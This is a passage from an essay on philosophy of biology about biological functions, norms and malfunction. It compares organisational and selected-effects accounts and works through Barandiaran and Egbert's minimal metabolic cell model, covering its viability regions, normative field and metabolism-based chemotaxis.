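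A single heartbeat, for example, drives blood forward and leaves the heart almost unchanged. Over a longer period, the heart's proteins break down and its cells have to replace them. Enzymes in those cells catalyse the necessary reactions, which need oxygen and nutrients. The lungs take in the oxygen, the gut takes in the nutrients, and the blood vessels deliver both, but blood moves through the vessels only because the heart pumps it. The heart's pumping today therefore helps to keep the heart in existence next month by keeping the rest of the body going.

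This keeps Wright's idea without mentioning ancestors, since the heart is still there because it pumps. But it explains only why the heart persists. An embryo's heart has to form before it can beat, so its pumping can't explain how it came to exist.

Mossio and colleagues give a definition with three conditions. A trait has a function if:

1. it contributes to maintaining the organisation of a system;
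2. that organisation helps to produce and maintain the trait;
3. the system is differentiated, which means that it makes several distinct parts that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

The heart meets all three conditions. The oxygen we breathe helps maintain us, but our bodies don't produce it, so it is useful without having a function. The same is presumably true of a metal pacemaker.

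A norm of this kind comes from the organism's own workings and concerns its present condition. If the heart stops, the cells no longer get what they need, and the rest of the body soon fails. If the eyes fail, the person can survive but must find new ways of getting around. We can therefore compare how serious two failures are by tracing what depends on each part, which Christensen and Bickhard count as an advantage over the selected-effects account.

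The organisational account has more trouble explaining failure. A heart that can't pump no longer contributes to maintaining the body, so it seems to have no function and nothing to fail at. Mossio and colleagues answer that dysfunction is relative to how organisms of a certain class maintain themselves. This restores the norm but makes one animal's norm depend on facts about others. It also doesn't explain how an organism can be doing badly while all its constraints still maintain one another.

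### How much of Kant remains?

*With Kant, Beyond Kant* argues that the organisational account makes purpose natural because it keeps epigenesis and drops design. On the paper's reading of Kant, we can call a malformed chick a failure only by comparing it with our idea of what a chick should be. In the organisational account, the standard comes from what the parts need from one another. A heart can work only if the lungs supply oxygen, and the lungs also need the heart.

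This creates a difficulty when an organism changes. A tadpole's gills and tail help keep it alive, but its body later dismantles them and grows lungs and legs. If the tadpole's norm were to preserve its present organisation, turning into a frog would violate it. The paper's answer, which draws on recent work by organisational theorists, is that no particular organ or function has to last, but each stage has to keep itself alive and an unbroken causal process has to link it to the next.

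That removes the contradiction, but it also removes a norm that design would have supplied. Suppose a tadpole never turns into a frog but stays healthy in its pond. By the organisational standard, it is hard to say that it has failed at anything. Perhaps it hasn't, since axolotls, a kind of salamander, usually keep their gills for life and stay healthy. But a selected-effects theorist can explain why we might judge the two animals differently, by pointing out that the tadpole's ancestors bred as frogs while the axolotl's bred with their gills. If growing up is a norm for tadpoles even when they could survive without it, history seems to explain that norm better than organisation does.

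### The candle flame

A candle flame also keeps itself going. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax it burns, and the rising hot air carries away the waste and draws in fresh oxygen. Something similar happens in a layer of liquid heated strongly enough from below. Billions of molecules begin to turn together in hexagonal cells, and each cell's pattern then determines which way its molecules turn. If norms come from self-maintenance, it seems a draught must be bad for the flame.

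Allen and Bickhard (2011), in *Normativity*, accept this conclusion and hold that anything that contributes to its own maintenance, including a flame, has "a normative stake in its own existence". Unlike a flame, which can only burn and goes out if conditions change too much, a bacterium can change how it maintains itself by switching between running and tumbling. They call this recursive self-maintenance, because the bacterium maintains its ability to maintain itself.

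Mossio and colleagues agree that a flame has closure, and they say that closure grounds norms, but they deny that any part of a flame has a function. This is because all the chemicals in a flame contribute to a single pattern, whereas a cell's membrane keeps its chemicals concentrated and its DNA serves as a template for making proteins. Later versions of the account require the constraints to maintain one another collectively, and a single pattern can't meet that requirement. But García-Valdecasas notes that in 2017 Mossio and Leonardo Bich were still willing to consider that such patterns might determine themselves in some minimal way.

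Differentiation explains why no part of a flame has a function, but not why a draught should be bad for a thing with many kinds of parts and not for a thing with one. A flame can also gutter for some time before it goes out, so we can't exclude it on the grounds that it has no state between burning well and going out. Recursive self-maintenance seems a better criterion, because a system that can do either of two things can do the wrong one. Allen and Bickhard use it to mark a more complex kind of norm, though, and anyone who used it to mark where norms begin would have to explain why being able to respond makes survival matter.

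Like flames, species and cities are awkward cases for this account. Christensen and Bickhard count them as autonomous systems on the grounds that they also generate themselves, which a species does through reproduction. Some readers will conclude that the account applies too widely, and others will see this as a discovery about species.

### Who benefits?

García-Valdecasas thinks that these cases lack a beneficiary. A bacterium benefits from swimming towards sugar. But when A, B and C help to make one another, each turn of the cycle produces new molecules, and the old ones gain nothing. He doesn't count the set of molecules as a beneficiary either, because he regards it as an abstraction. He finds the same gap in closure of constraints. Organisational theorists show that the constraints maintain one another, but they never argue that this happens for the sake of an individual.

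He adds that hearts are necessary for heart attacks as well as for circulation, so a heart's being necessary for something can't show that this is its function. That is true, but it doesn't count against Mossio and colleagues, who treat an effect as a function only if it helps to maintain the organism, which heart attacks don't do.

Organisational theorists can answer the main objection by saying that the organism is the closed network, so there is no further individual to look for. Christensen and Bickhard similarly use the cohesion of the whole system as the standard for judging what its processes do. They deny that this is circular, because cohesion and work can occur separately. A rock holds together without doing any work, and many processes do work without contributing to their own cohesion. In an autonomous system, the work helps produce the cohesion.

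This explains what the beneficiary would be, but not why continuing to exist benefits it. The same gap appeared in the step from "this cell will die without sugar" to "this cell ought to find some". The explanation will probably satisfy someone who already accepts that death is bad for a bacterium, but anyone who doubts that will see only that a network is about to stop.

García-Valdecasas wants to add a higher-order constraint that unifies the others and keeps the whole from falling apart. His example is the autogen, a hypothetical molecular system that the anthropologist Terrence Deacon proposed. García-Valdecasas argues that ordinary self-organising processes use up the energy differences that drive them, as a flame burns down its candle, and that a true individual has to resist this tendency. That may well be a real physical difference between flames and cells. But he describes the constraint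 as having the goal of preventing its own dissolution, and a sceptic can ask whose good that goal serves, which is the same question the sceptic asks about closure.

### Can the two accounts be combined?

Mossio and colleagues expect the two accounts to agree about most traits, because the parts an organism most depends on are usually old, and selection has usually acted on them. The accounts disagree about traits that have stopped helping and traits that have only just begun to help. If selection once favoured a trait that now does nothing, a selected-effects theorist says it still has its function, and an organisational theorist says it used to have one. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith narrowed this disagreement by counting only recent selection. But the accounts still disagree about the first light-sensitive patch, which has a function only on the organisational account.

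Christensen and Bickhard still give history a role in explaining what it is for a part to *have* a function, as opposed to merely serving one. They mention passengers on long flights, who sometimes develop blood clots because they sit still for hours. Leg movement helps the heart circulate blood. They ask whether pumping blood is therefore a function of the calf muscles, and think a selected-effects theorist will struggle to say.

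The example also suggests that the two accounts could explain different norms, with history setting what a part is supposed to do and organisation setting what is good or bad for the organism. The passenger's heart may be pumping as hearts always have, and the calf muscles may be healthy. No part has departed from what selection favoured, but the blood isn't circulating as the body needs it to, which is bad for the passenger. The opposite can happen too. Tiny muscles in the skin helped keep our furry ancestors warm by raising their hair. If those muscles don't work in someone today, they may be failing at what selection once favoured, but the person is hardly worse off.

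A part can therefore work properly in an organism that is in trouble, or fail without harming the organism. History gives a good standard for judging parts, including those that no longer work. But what is good or bad for a whole organism seems to depend on how it is organised now, which is why the double with no ancestors would still need its heart.

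## How can an organism be doing badly without being dead?

Most patients that vets and doctors see are alive but doing badly. An account that bases norms on survival has to explain how this is possible. If an organism's norms are simply its conditions of survival, any organism that violates one is already dead. Researchers have tried to describe the states between health and death with mathematical models of how an organism's state changes over time.

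### Essential variables

These models start from a definition of survival in Ross Ashby's *Design for a Brain* (1952). Ashby worked in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, and wanted to define survival by things an experimenter could measure. Matter and energy are indestructible, so a physical system can change drastically without any event that obviously counts as death. Yet people can easily tell a live horse from a dead one and, as Ashby remarked, pay quite different prices for them.

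Ashby proposed that an animal stays alive as long as certain variables, which he called the essential variables, stay within certain limits. A man soon dies if his systolic blood pressure falls from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, but shortening his hair from four inches to one has little effect. The essential variables also depend on one another. Once a rat's pulse stops, its breathing soon stops too, its temperature falls to that of the room, and bacteria multiply in its tissues.

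An experimenter can find the essential variables by starting animals of one species in many different states. An animal soon returns to normal after a large change in some variables, but after a large change in the essential ones it moves further and further from normal until it has become something very different. Ashby admitted that this test wouldn't divide the variables sharply into essential and inessential, but he needed only a rough order of importance. He could then define survival as a course of behaviour that takes no essential variable outside its limits.

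Suppose an animal's essential variables are its reserves of food and water. Each possible state is then a point on a plane, with food on one axis and water on the other. The states in which the animal can live form a region of the plane, and its life is a path that stays inside that region until it dies. Beer called an animal's behaviour adaptive only as long as it keeps the path inside the region, and the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin built a detailed theory of such constraints. Barandiaran and Egbert sum up the resulting norm as "do not cross the boundary".

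Survival limits only separate living animals from dead ones. A rat whose blood pressure is just within the limit is as much alive as any other rat, and once it crosses the limit it is dead. Distance from the limit comes in degrees, but it can be a misleading measure of how well an animal is doing. Someone who has just fallen from a high window still has a normal temperature and plenty of oxygen in her blood, though she is about to hit the ground. A runner who has just won a race is fine even with a pulse near its maximum.

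### Who draws the boundary?

Ashby's limits were facts about real animals, but researchers who build computer models usually have to set the limits themselves. McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer (2025), in *Matters of Life and Death in Computational Cell Biology*, reviewed how models of cells handle death and found very little consistency. In some tumour models, tissue dies where oxygen falls below a critical level. In a detailed model of *E. coli* colonies under antibiotics, a cell dies when a hole in its wall passes a critical size. Models of apoptosis, the process by which a cell dismantles itself, often track the enzymes that do the dismantling without specifying what level of them counts as death. This omission matters because cells sometimes recover after events that biologists had thought were points of no return.

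A threshold of this kind can be a good estimate of where real cells die, but the simulated cell's own workings don't produce it. If the programmer deleted the rule about the hole in the wall, the simulated cell would carry on past the critical size.

Barandiaran and Egbert found a milder version of this problem in their own earlier models. The boundary in those models did belong to the simulated cell, but it was crude. The cell died when it ran out of catalysts or when its membrane stretched until it burst. Living things usually lose the ability to sustain themselves long before they fall apart. At first a change in their surroundings can still save them, but this gets harder with time. A model that counts only the final collapse as a violation leaves out this period of decline.

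### Adaptivity

Autopoiesis has the same defect as Ashby's boundary, since a network either produces itself or doesn't. In 2005 Ezequiel Di Paolo, who later co-wrote *Defining Agency*, made a first repair by adding a property he called adaptivity.

Barandiaran and Egbert quote a definition in which an adaptive system can, at least in some circumstances, regulate its own states and its relation to its environment. When it is close enough to the boundary of viability, it distinguishes tendencies that lead towards the boundary from those that lead away. It then weakens or reverses the first kind, so that it never reaches the boundary while still moving outwards.

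This adds direction and speed, which the example of the person falling from the window shows we need. An organism can now be doing badly while every essential variable is within its limits, because it is on course to cross one of those limits. If it can change course, the failure is reversible.

Barandiaran and Egbert regard this as perhaps the most complete definition of adaptivity available, but they couldn't measure anything with it. It leaves open how close to the boundary is "sufficiently close", how a modeller should define a tendency, whether there is only one kind of boundary, and whether a system could cross it and come back. The direction in which a system is moving can also mislead. A person's reserves move towards starvation between any two meals, but that alone doesn't mean the person is doing badly.

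### A cell reduced to one reaction

To answer these questions, Barandiaran and Egbert built a model in which the boundary follows from the chemistry. The model reduces the hundreds of substances in a real metabolism to two quantities. A is the concentration of everything in the cell's reaction network, treated as a single autocatalyst, a substance that speeds up its own production. F is the concentration of food, meaning all the materials and energy the network needs.

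When two units of A meet one unit of F, they can turn it into a third unit of A. The reaction can also run backwards, so that three units of A become two units of A and one of F. And A steadily decays into waste that has no further effect. The concentration of A therefore changes at this rate:

- dA/dt = −kb·A³/6 + kf·F·A²/2 − kd·A

The first term is the reverse reaction, the second is the production of A from food, and the third is decay. Barandiaran and Egbert set kb to 0.45 and kf and kd to 1, in arbitrary units.

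The three terms grow at different speeds as A increases, which gives the model its interesting behaviour. With food fixed at F = 1.4, the equation gives these values:

| A | Made from food | Lost to the reverse reaction | Lost to decay | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 11.2 | 4.8 | 4.0 | +2.4 |
| 9 | 56.7 | 54.7 | 9.0 | −7.0 |

When A is scarce, its molecules rarely meet, and decay outpaces production. At moderate levels, production outpaces decay. When A is plentiful, the reverse reaction takes over and reduces it. So at F = 1.4, A can stay constant at three levels: 0, about 1.76 and about 7.57. The levels at 0 and 7.57 are stable, so A returns to them after a small disturbance. The level at 1.76 is unstable. A cell with slightly more A than this grows until it reaches 7.57, and a cell with slightly less shrinks towards 0.

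We can find these levels for any amount of food. Put the constants into the equation and set the rate of change to zero. One solution is A = 0, which is death. For any other solution we can divide through by A, which leaves:

- −0.075A² + 0.5FA − 1 = 0
- F = 2/A + 0.15A

The last line gives the amount of food, F, that would hold a cell steady at a given A. As A rises, 2/A falls and 0.15A grows. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, at A ≈ 3.65, where F is about 1.095. With less food than this, no cell can hold steady at any living level of A, and every cell dies however much A it starts with.

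When A is below 3.65, the curve F = 2/A + 0.15A is the boundary of viability. A cell with food above the curve grows, and one with food below it shrinks. When A is above 3.65, the curve gives the stable levels at which well-fed cells settle, and a cell needs only F above 1.095 to stay viable.

The reaction rates determine this boundary. If A decayed twice as fast, a cell would need F above about 1.55 instead of 1.095. A also grows on one side of the boundary and shrinks on the other, whereas the critical hole in the simulated cell wall marks no such change in the chemistry.

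### Dying and recovering

Barandiaran and Egbert define viability space as the space of a system's essential variables together with the environmental conditions it needs. This changes Ashby's picture, in which the axes were all properties of the animal. In the model there is one axis for A and one for F, so the same cell can be safe in one environment and in danger in another. The space divides into these regions:

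- In the viable region, the cell will stay alive if F doesn't change.
- In the precarious region, the cell is alive but will die unless F rises.
- In the terminal region, the cell is still alive but will die however F changes.
- At A = 0, the cell is dead.

A cell with A = 3 and F = 1.0 makes 4.5 units of A per unit of time and loses about 5.0, so A is falling at a rate of about 0.5. There is too little food to hold A steady at any level above zero, so the cell will die if nothing changes. But it is still alive, and if F jumps above 2/3 + 0.15 × 3, or about 1.12, production exceeds losses and the cell recovers. With F at 1.2, A climbs to about 5.6 and stays there.

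A living cell is doing badly if it will die unless its surroundings change. Neither the amount of A nor whether it is rising or falling is enough to tell. A cell with A = 10 and F = 1.0 has plenty of A but is dying, while a cell with A = 2 and F = 1.4 is recovering. In a cell with A = 10 and F = 1.4, A is falling fast, but nothing is wrong because it will stop at 7.57.

In the model, a cell can cross the boundary between the viable and precarious regions in both directions, but a cell that enters the terminal region doesn't return. This is also a reply to Di Paolo's critics on whether a system can cross a boundary and come back.

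### The normative field

The regions still don't distinguish one precarious cell from another. Barandiaran and Egbert therefore add the normative field, which gives the smallest change in conditions that would bring the system back to safety from each precarious state. In their model, this is the smallest constant *rate* of increase in F that would get the cell into the viable region before it is too late.

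This is different from the jump to 1.12 in the example. If F rises gradually, A goes on falling in the meantime, and a cell with less A needs more food to recover. A slow rise can therefore take F well past 1.12 and still fail. Solving the equation numerically for cells that start at F = 1.0, with nothing to limit how far F can rise, gives these figures:

| Starting A | F must exceed this if it jumps at once | Slowest steady rise in F that saves the cell |
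|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.12 | about 0.06 per unit of time |
| 2 | 1.30 | about 0.24 per unit of time |
| 1 | 2.15 | about 1.1 per unit of time |

If F rises by 0.05 per unit of time from the first of these states, the cell dies even though its food keeps increasing. If F rises by 0.07 instead, A falls from 3 to about 2.25 before it rises again, at which point F is about 1.23.

Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, explains the choice of a rate with the example of a hungry animal. An animal that hasn't eaten for a while doesn't have to eat all it needs at once. It can start slowly as long as it keeps eating, but the closer it is to starving, the faster it has to start. If the norm only required the animal to return to safety before the last possible moment, we couldn't fault it until then.

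The field gives norms a size, which is zero in the viable region, where nothing has to change, and grows as the cell runs out of time. This size is the minimum required, so an animal that eats more than it must does not violate the norm. Barandiaran and Egbert then gave their cell a way to move through its environment so that they could compare what it did with what the field required.

The field measures urgency, which is only one way things can be bad. Someone with a slow fatal disease and someone choking on food are both in danger, but the field would be much larger for the person choking. That seems right for deciding what has to happen now, but the field would be a poor guide to who is worse off overall, since the choking person may be completely well a minute later.

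### The point of no return

The reaction rates fix the boundary between the viable and precarious regions, but the start of the terminal region depends on an extra assumption. Barandiaran and Egbert assume that something limits how fast F can increase, such as how quickly food can pass through the cell's membrane. If F could jump to any value, there would be no terminal region, since even a cell with A = 0.1 would recover if F rose at once to a little over 20. The assumption is reasonable for a real cell, but the equation doesn't include a membrane, and they don't give the limit a value.

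Death itself raises a similar problem. When A is very small, the equation reduces to dA/dt ≈ −A, so A halves roughly every 0.7 units of time but never quite reaches zero, which means that, strictly speaking, the model cell never finishes dying.

McShaffrey and Beer (2026), in *Viability Space Decomposition*, distinguish dying, a process that takes time and belongs to life, from death, the event that ends it. They warn against equating death with a system's final resting state, because the organism is gone long before then. A dead body, for example, takes some hours to cool to room temperature. Barandiaran accepts the point for this model. A cell needs a certain amount of A to repair its membrane, and it would probably fall apart well before A ran out.

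In their own method, McShaffrey and Beer start with a boundary between life and death and work out which states inside it lead across it. They call a state asymptotically viable if an organism that starts there survives indefinitely, and transiently viable if it eventually dies. An organism can be heading towards a healthy steady state and still die before it gets there. For example, at F = 1.4, a cell in Barandiaran and Egbert's model grows towards A = 7.57, so it would die on the way if it burst at A = 7. McShaffrey and Beer can therefore handle death more exactly, but the modeller has to supply the boundary. McShaffrey and colleagues hope to learn how living systems generate such limits by studying idealised models in which individuals emerge from simpler parts.

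*A theoretical basis for cell deaths* (2024) instead defines a dead state as one from which a cell can't return to being alive. The method calculates whether the cell could reach any living state by controlling its enzyme reactions. This could help with bacteria that seem alive but won't grow in culture, which biologists disagree about. But it also seems to count a cell in the terminal region as dead while its metabolism is still running. Someone who has received a fatal dose of radiation may walk and talk for days, and it would be odd to call her dead. The method also needs a list of living states to begin with, so it can't explain what makes them living.

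For understanding norms, it seems better to count the terminal region as part of life, because a condition can be bad even if it can't improve.

### Ill, but not in danger

Many sick organisms aren't dying, and they don't seem to fall in the precarious region. Barandiaran suggests that some illnesses are better understood as a shrinking of the region in which an organism can live, an idea that draws on Canguilhem's work.

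Suppose that A decays 20 per cent faster in the model, so that kd is 1.2. At F = 1.4 the cell still has a stable living level, now about 7.1 instead of 7.57. It is in its viable region, and the normative field is zero. But it now needs F to stay above 1.2 instead of 1.095. If an accident destroys some of its A, it needs more than about 2.26 left to recover, compared with 1.76 before. So a shortage or injury that the cell would have survived before could now kill it.

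In this framework, a cell can do badly in at least two ways. It can be on a path towards death, or a smaller disturbance can be enough to put it on one. The normative field captures only the first. A complete measure would also have to include how much disturbance the cell can survive and how likely such disturbances are where it lives.

The limits can also widen. Barandiaran and Egbert mention animals that build up a tolerance to a poison through gradual exposure and then survive doses that would have killed them quickly at the start. Their model doesn't include this, because its reaction rates never change.

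An organism may also have no viable region at all. Barandiaran considers a cell that bursts if it takes in too much food. Suppose that such a cell follows the 2014 model and bursts when A reaches 3.5. The model's stable living levels are all at 3.65 or above, so the cell can't settle at any of them. With plenty of food it grows until it bursts, and with too little it starves. It can survive only by alternating between more food and less. To allow for such cases, Barandiaran and Egbert had added that a system could also escape danger by reaching a precarious state with the opposite tendency.

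Barandiaran thinks that real life is more like this, because all known organisms regulate themselves continuously. If your breathing stopped and nothing else changed, you would die within minutes, so with your breathing held at zero, you are always in a precarious region. You aren't always doing badly, though, since you do breathe. Which states count as precarious depends on which processes we hold fixed. His method is to pick one process, such as breathing, and ask what the rest of the body needs from it. To study the heart instead, he would assume that breathing goes on as usual.

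### When a part works badly

This makes the normative field a standard for parts as well as whole organisms. The organisational account needed a standard for failing parts. Mossio and colleagues had at first judged such parts by comparison with other organisms of the same class.

Cristian Saborido, Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio later proposed an answer with two levels of norms, which Barandiaran describes and criticises. The first level consists of the processes that keep the body going, such as digestion and blood circulation. The second consists of the processes that adjust the first when circumstances change. A part malfunctions if it meets the needs of the way the body currently maintains itself but fails to change when the second-level processes act to shift the body to a different way.

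One example is a coronary artery, which supplies blood to the heart muscle. When an animal is in danger, its nervous system prepares the body to run, and its heart pumps faster and needs more blood. An artery that carried enough blood at rest malfunctions if it can't widen enough to meet this need.

This view is attractive because the standard comes from inside the animal. The body itself demands a wider artery, so no comparison with other animals is necessary. The view also fits medical practice, since doctors put patients on a treadmill to find faults in the heart's blood supply that don't show at rest.

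Barandiaran objects that the account leaves out too much. Suppose the artery stiffens and narrows so that too little blood flows even at rest, which will do harm in the medium term. No regulatory process has signaled for a change, so on this definition the artery isn't malfunctioning. Or suppose the artery is sound but the nervous system fails to respond to danger. The nervous system is the highest regulator involved, so nothing above it could signal for a change, and it can't malfunction either. The definition also doesn't distinguish a faulty artery from a faulty signal when the artery fails to widen.

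A defender might say that earlier regulation set the artery's range at rest, perhaps while the animal was developing. Barandiaran replies that the definition still requires a malfunctioning part to satisfy the first-level norms, and an artery that is too narrow at rest violates them.

He traces the trouble to two assumptions. One is that a function is all or nothing, so degrees of success have to come from a second set of norms. The other is that regulation works like a switch. Some regulation does, as when a bacterium turns on the genes for digesting lactose, but the enzymes that control the breakdown of sugar usually speed it up or slow it down by degrees. Hormone levels also rise and fall gradually, and a heart is rarely fully at rest or fully under stress.

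On Barandiaran's alternative, a part works properly when its effects move the organism in the direction that the normative field requires, and do so fast enough. It can then fall short in three ways, which he illustrates with the control of body temperature:

- It is subfunctional if it acts in the right direction but too slowly, for instance by warming a cold animal less quickly than it needs.
- It is malfunctional if it acts in the wrong direction or at random, for instance by cooling an animal that is already cold.
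- It is nonfunctional if it has no effect when one is needed.

A coronary artery that widens too little is subfunctional, as is one that is too narrow at rest. A nervous system that fails to respond to danger is nonfunctional. All three fail by the same kind of norm, so Barandiaran doesn't need a second level. He can still agree that regulation and basic maintenance are different kinds of process.

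Identifying which part has failed is harder. If a cell isn't getting enough food, its uptake channels may be slow, or it may be swimming too slowly up the food gradient. Barandiaran proposes varying each part, within the range physically possible for it, to see whether the change would have been enough to feed the cell. If the channels are already working as fast as they can, the swimming is at fault. If an inhibitor is blocking the channels because the enzyme that normally neutralises it is missing, the dysfunction is in the channels, but the missing enzyme is responsible for it. Christensen had attributed such failures to the whole system, because an artificial heart would remove the dysfunction. But that makes it unclear how we can say that someone has a pacemaker *because* her heart is faulty.

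Compensation creates a further difficulty. When one kidney fails, the other grows and filters more blood, so the body may get all the filtering it needs. By the standard of the field, nothing seems to be wrong. Barandiaran answers that the extra work gradually scars the remaining kidney. Likewise, when a knee ligament tears, the surrounding muscles can stabilise the joint, but the altered movement wears down the cartilage.

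This works when the failure does harm. But many people who donate a kidney stay healthy for the rest of their lives. If one of someone's kidneys failed and the other worked as well as a donor's remaining kidney, there might be no lasting harm, yet the first kidney would still have failed. Barandiaran adds that the body is also laid out for two kidneys, with blood vessels and a ureter on each side. That suggests something is missing, but the layout is evidence of how human bodies are usually built or how they evolved, and he wanted to avoid using either as a standard.

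Other philosophers accept a comparison with the usual case. *Rethinking Biological Functions* describes the difficulty of defining malfunction by what an individual trait contributes to a goal, and a newer proposal based on what traits of that type regularly contribute. On this proposal, a failed kidney still has the function of filtering blood because kidneys regularly do that for the organisms that have them. This easily accounts for the second kidney, but it again makes the norm for one animal depend on other animals.

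An organism can also do badly when none of its parts is malfunctioning, like a passenger who develops a blood clot on a long flight. *Biological mistake theory and the question of function* argues that organisms' mistakes aren't just a kind of malfunction. For example, a bacterium might swim towards a harmless chemical that binds to the same receptor as sugar. Its receptors, flagella and metabolism are working as usual, but it is using up energy it needs to find food.

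## What would make a system follow a norm because it is its own?

A bacterium can swim towards a useless chemical because its receptor controls where it swims, while its metabolism determines whether the chemical is any use to it. Most chemicals that fit the receptor are food, so swimming towards them usually benefits the bacterium. But nothing about the receptor guarantees this, so the bacterium may be doing what is good for it without doing it *because* it is good for it.

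The processes that establish a system's norms may have no causal connection with the processes that make it follow them, which Barandiaran and Egbert call the dissociation problem. They found this separation in most existing models, including those in which the researcher sets the limits of survival by hand. In other models, the limits emerged from a simulated metabolism, but the simulated cell did nothing to stay within them, so they gave their own model cell a way to swim.

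### A cell that climbs towards food

The cell lives on a flat surface where food is most concentrated at one point and gets scarcer in every direction from there. It runs and tumbles like *E. coli*. At each step it compares the food around it with the food a hundredth of a time unit earlier. It runs if the amount hasn't fallen and tumbles if it has. The comparison includes a random error, so the cell sometimes runs the wrong way.

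Barandiaran and Egbert show the paths of three cells that started at different distances from the peak:

- One cell moved slightly away from the food and then towards it. When its A (the concentration of everything in its reaction network) had fallen to about 2, it was heading the right way, but it couldn't reach enough food in time and died.
- Another started in the precarious region. It swam towards the food, turned away, turned back and reached the viable region. It then strayed out once more before returning for good, so it made two mistakes and recovered from both.
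- The last cell also survived and stayed in the viable region.

The normative field gives the smallest change in conditions that would save the cell. Barandiaran and Egbert define norm-following as behaviour whose effect correlates positively with this field. Behaviour that changes conditions in the opposite direction goes against the norm. By this definition, the cell that died was following its norm near the end, but too slowly. Similarly, we'd say that a drowning swimmer who heads for the shore is doing the right thing.

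To see which cells could save themselves, Barandiaran and Egbert replaced the noisy swimming with a perfect climb. If x is the cell's distance from the peak and F is the concentration of food, the model becomes:

- F = 2e^(−x²)
- dx/dt = −0.1x
- so dF/dt = 0.2·F·ln(2/F)

At F = 1.0, the climb raises F by about 0.14 per unit of time. To survive from there, a cell with A = 3 needs a steady rise of only about 0.06, while a cell with A = 2 needs about 0.24. Solving the equations numerically confirms that the first cell lives, with its A falling to about 2.7 before recovering, and that the second dies. Cells that start at F = 1.0 survive if their starting A is above a threshold slightly under 2.5.

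The cell with A = 3 is in what Barandiaran and Egbert call the adaptive region, where a cell would die if it did nothing, but can save itself by its own behaviour. The cell with A = 2 is in the futile region, where its behaviour can't save it. A faster swimmer with the same chemistry might survive from the same starting point, and so might the same cell on a steeper gradient. The terminal region, by contrast, depends on limits within the cell itself. A cell in the futile region can follow its norm fully, swimming straight towards the food, and still die.

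### Following a norm blindly

The model cell's swimming depends only on F, so it swims the same way whether its A is 1 or 10. This works because more food is always better in the model. But if we changed the metabolism so that the food became a poison, the cell would still swim towards it.

Barandiaran and Egbert admit that such a system follows its norms "blindly", and they ask whether we can call it an agent. They add that it may fail to meet the requirement of interactional asymmetry, since its surroundings drive everything it does.

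Natural selection can explain why real bacteria have receptors that mostly respond to food, but under that explanation the bacteria cannot detect their own norms. Barandiaran and Egbert asked whether another explanation was possible.

The difficulty comes partly from their view that norms are only facts about how the cell would fare under various conditions, which is why they call norms virtual. A cell can respond only to something present, such as the concentration of a chemical, so it can't detect these facts directly.

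But the facts that make up the norm depend on things that *are* present. In the model, how much help a cell needs depends on its current A and F. If A also affected the swimming, the process that establishes the norm would help to produce the behaviour that follows it. Barandiaran and Egbert point out that this requires a limit from the metabolism itself, because only then does crossing it change how A behaves. If a programmer just wrote the limit in, the cell would have nothing to respond to.

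Some philosophers have recently proposed a stricter criterion, that differences between better and worse must guide the behaviour as it happens. Behaviour that turns out well by accident doesn't meet it, nor does behaviour that occurs merely because learning or selection favoured it in the past. The criterion is modelled on human motivation but doesn't require consciousness. For example, someone with a vague discomfort may shift about in her chair before she knows what is wrong or what would help. She has no particular goal, but some changes feel better than others. By contrast, radiation can kill us, but we can't sense it, so the norm of avoiding it doesn't guide what we do unless we have an instrument to detect it.

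This seems to capture what is missing from the blind cell. But if norms are virtual, no organism can respond to better and worse as such, only to something that correlates with them. We then need to know why responding to one correlate counts as being guided by the organism's own norms and responding to another doesn't.

### Letting metabolism steer

One candidate is the state of the system's metabolism. In *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010) simulated a bacterium that finds food without sensors.

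They were questioning a view that went back to the biologist Julius Adler. In 1969 Adler reported that *E. coli* swam towards some chemicals it couldn't digest and ignored others that it digested extensively. Some mutants had also lost their attraction to a chemical but could still metabolise it. Biologists concluded that metabolism builds the swimming machinery but doesn't influence where the bacterium swims from moment to moment. Egbert and colleagues distinguish three possibilities:

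- In metabolism-independent chemotaxis, receptors respond to chemicals outside the cell, and metabolism has no short-term influence.
- In metabolism-dependent chemotaxis, the cell has a dedicated signalling pathway, but metabolism influences it.
- In metabolism-based chemotaxis, metabolism acts on the swimming directly, without dedicated sensors or pathways.

Egbert and colleagues' model is metabolism-based. The simulated bacterium contains a catalyst that uses an energy source to turn raw material into more of the catalyst. The catalyst also decays, so it disappears if supplies run out. The more catalyst there is, the more likely the bacterium is to tumble. A well-fed bacterium therefore tumbles almost constantly and stays in place, while a hungry one runs and wanders. They call this strategy selective stopping. When they spread 100 simulated bacteria evenly over a square with food at one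 spot, the bacteria gathered around the food.

A single fixed sensor could do that too. The other experiments changed what the bacteria needed or could use:

- When a second kind of food was available everywhere, the bacteria stopped gathering around the first, because they already had enough.
- With two foods in different corners, the bacteria gathered around both. An inhibitor then made one of them indigestible, and the bacteria left that corner but continued to gather in the other.
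- When food was plentiful everywhere and a toxin spread from one spot, the bacteria moved away from the toxin, although they had no receptor for it.
- One food was useless until a bacterium had picked up another chemical from a strip on the far side of the square. Only bacteria that had been through the strip gathered around that food.
- In the last experiment, the energy source and the raw material increased in different directions, and a toxin lay between. The bacteria gathered where their metabolism could run well, not where either ingredient was most plentiful.

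A receptor responds to whatever binds to it, regardless of what that chemical does inside the cell. A bacterium that relies on receptors can avoid a new toxin only if it has a receptor that fits the toxin. Egbert and colleagues imagine two chemicals that are poisonous separately but nourishing together. A bacterium whose movement depends on its metabolism would avoid each alone and gather where they mix, even if none of its ancestors had met either. A bacterium with fixed receptors would have to evolve special machinery to do the same.

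*Self-preserving mechanisms in motile oil droplets* (Egbert, 2021) describes a simple way to tell the difference: change what the system needs and see whether its behaviour changes too. If mutant bacteria can no longer digest a chemical but still swim towards it, their metabolism doesn't control where they swim. The blind cell fails this test, and the metabolism-based bacterium passes it.

This closes much of the gap, but the modellers chose whether the catalyst would promote or suppress tumbling. If they had made it suppress tumbling instead, a well-fed bacterium would swim away from its food and a starving one would stay where it was. Its metabolism would still control its movement, but in a way that led to its death. So it can't be enough for metabolism to influence behaviour if the behaviour is to follow the norm.

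Egbert and colleagues also chose the reaction energies so that the model would show the phenomena that interested them. They acknowledge that a simple reaction that doesn't produce its own catalyst could have captured much of the behaviour. This suggests that the bacterium responds to how much of a certain product it contains, and that this amount is a good thing to respond to because of the product's role in self-maintenance.

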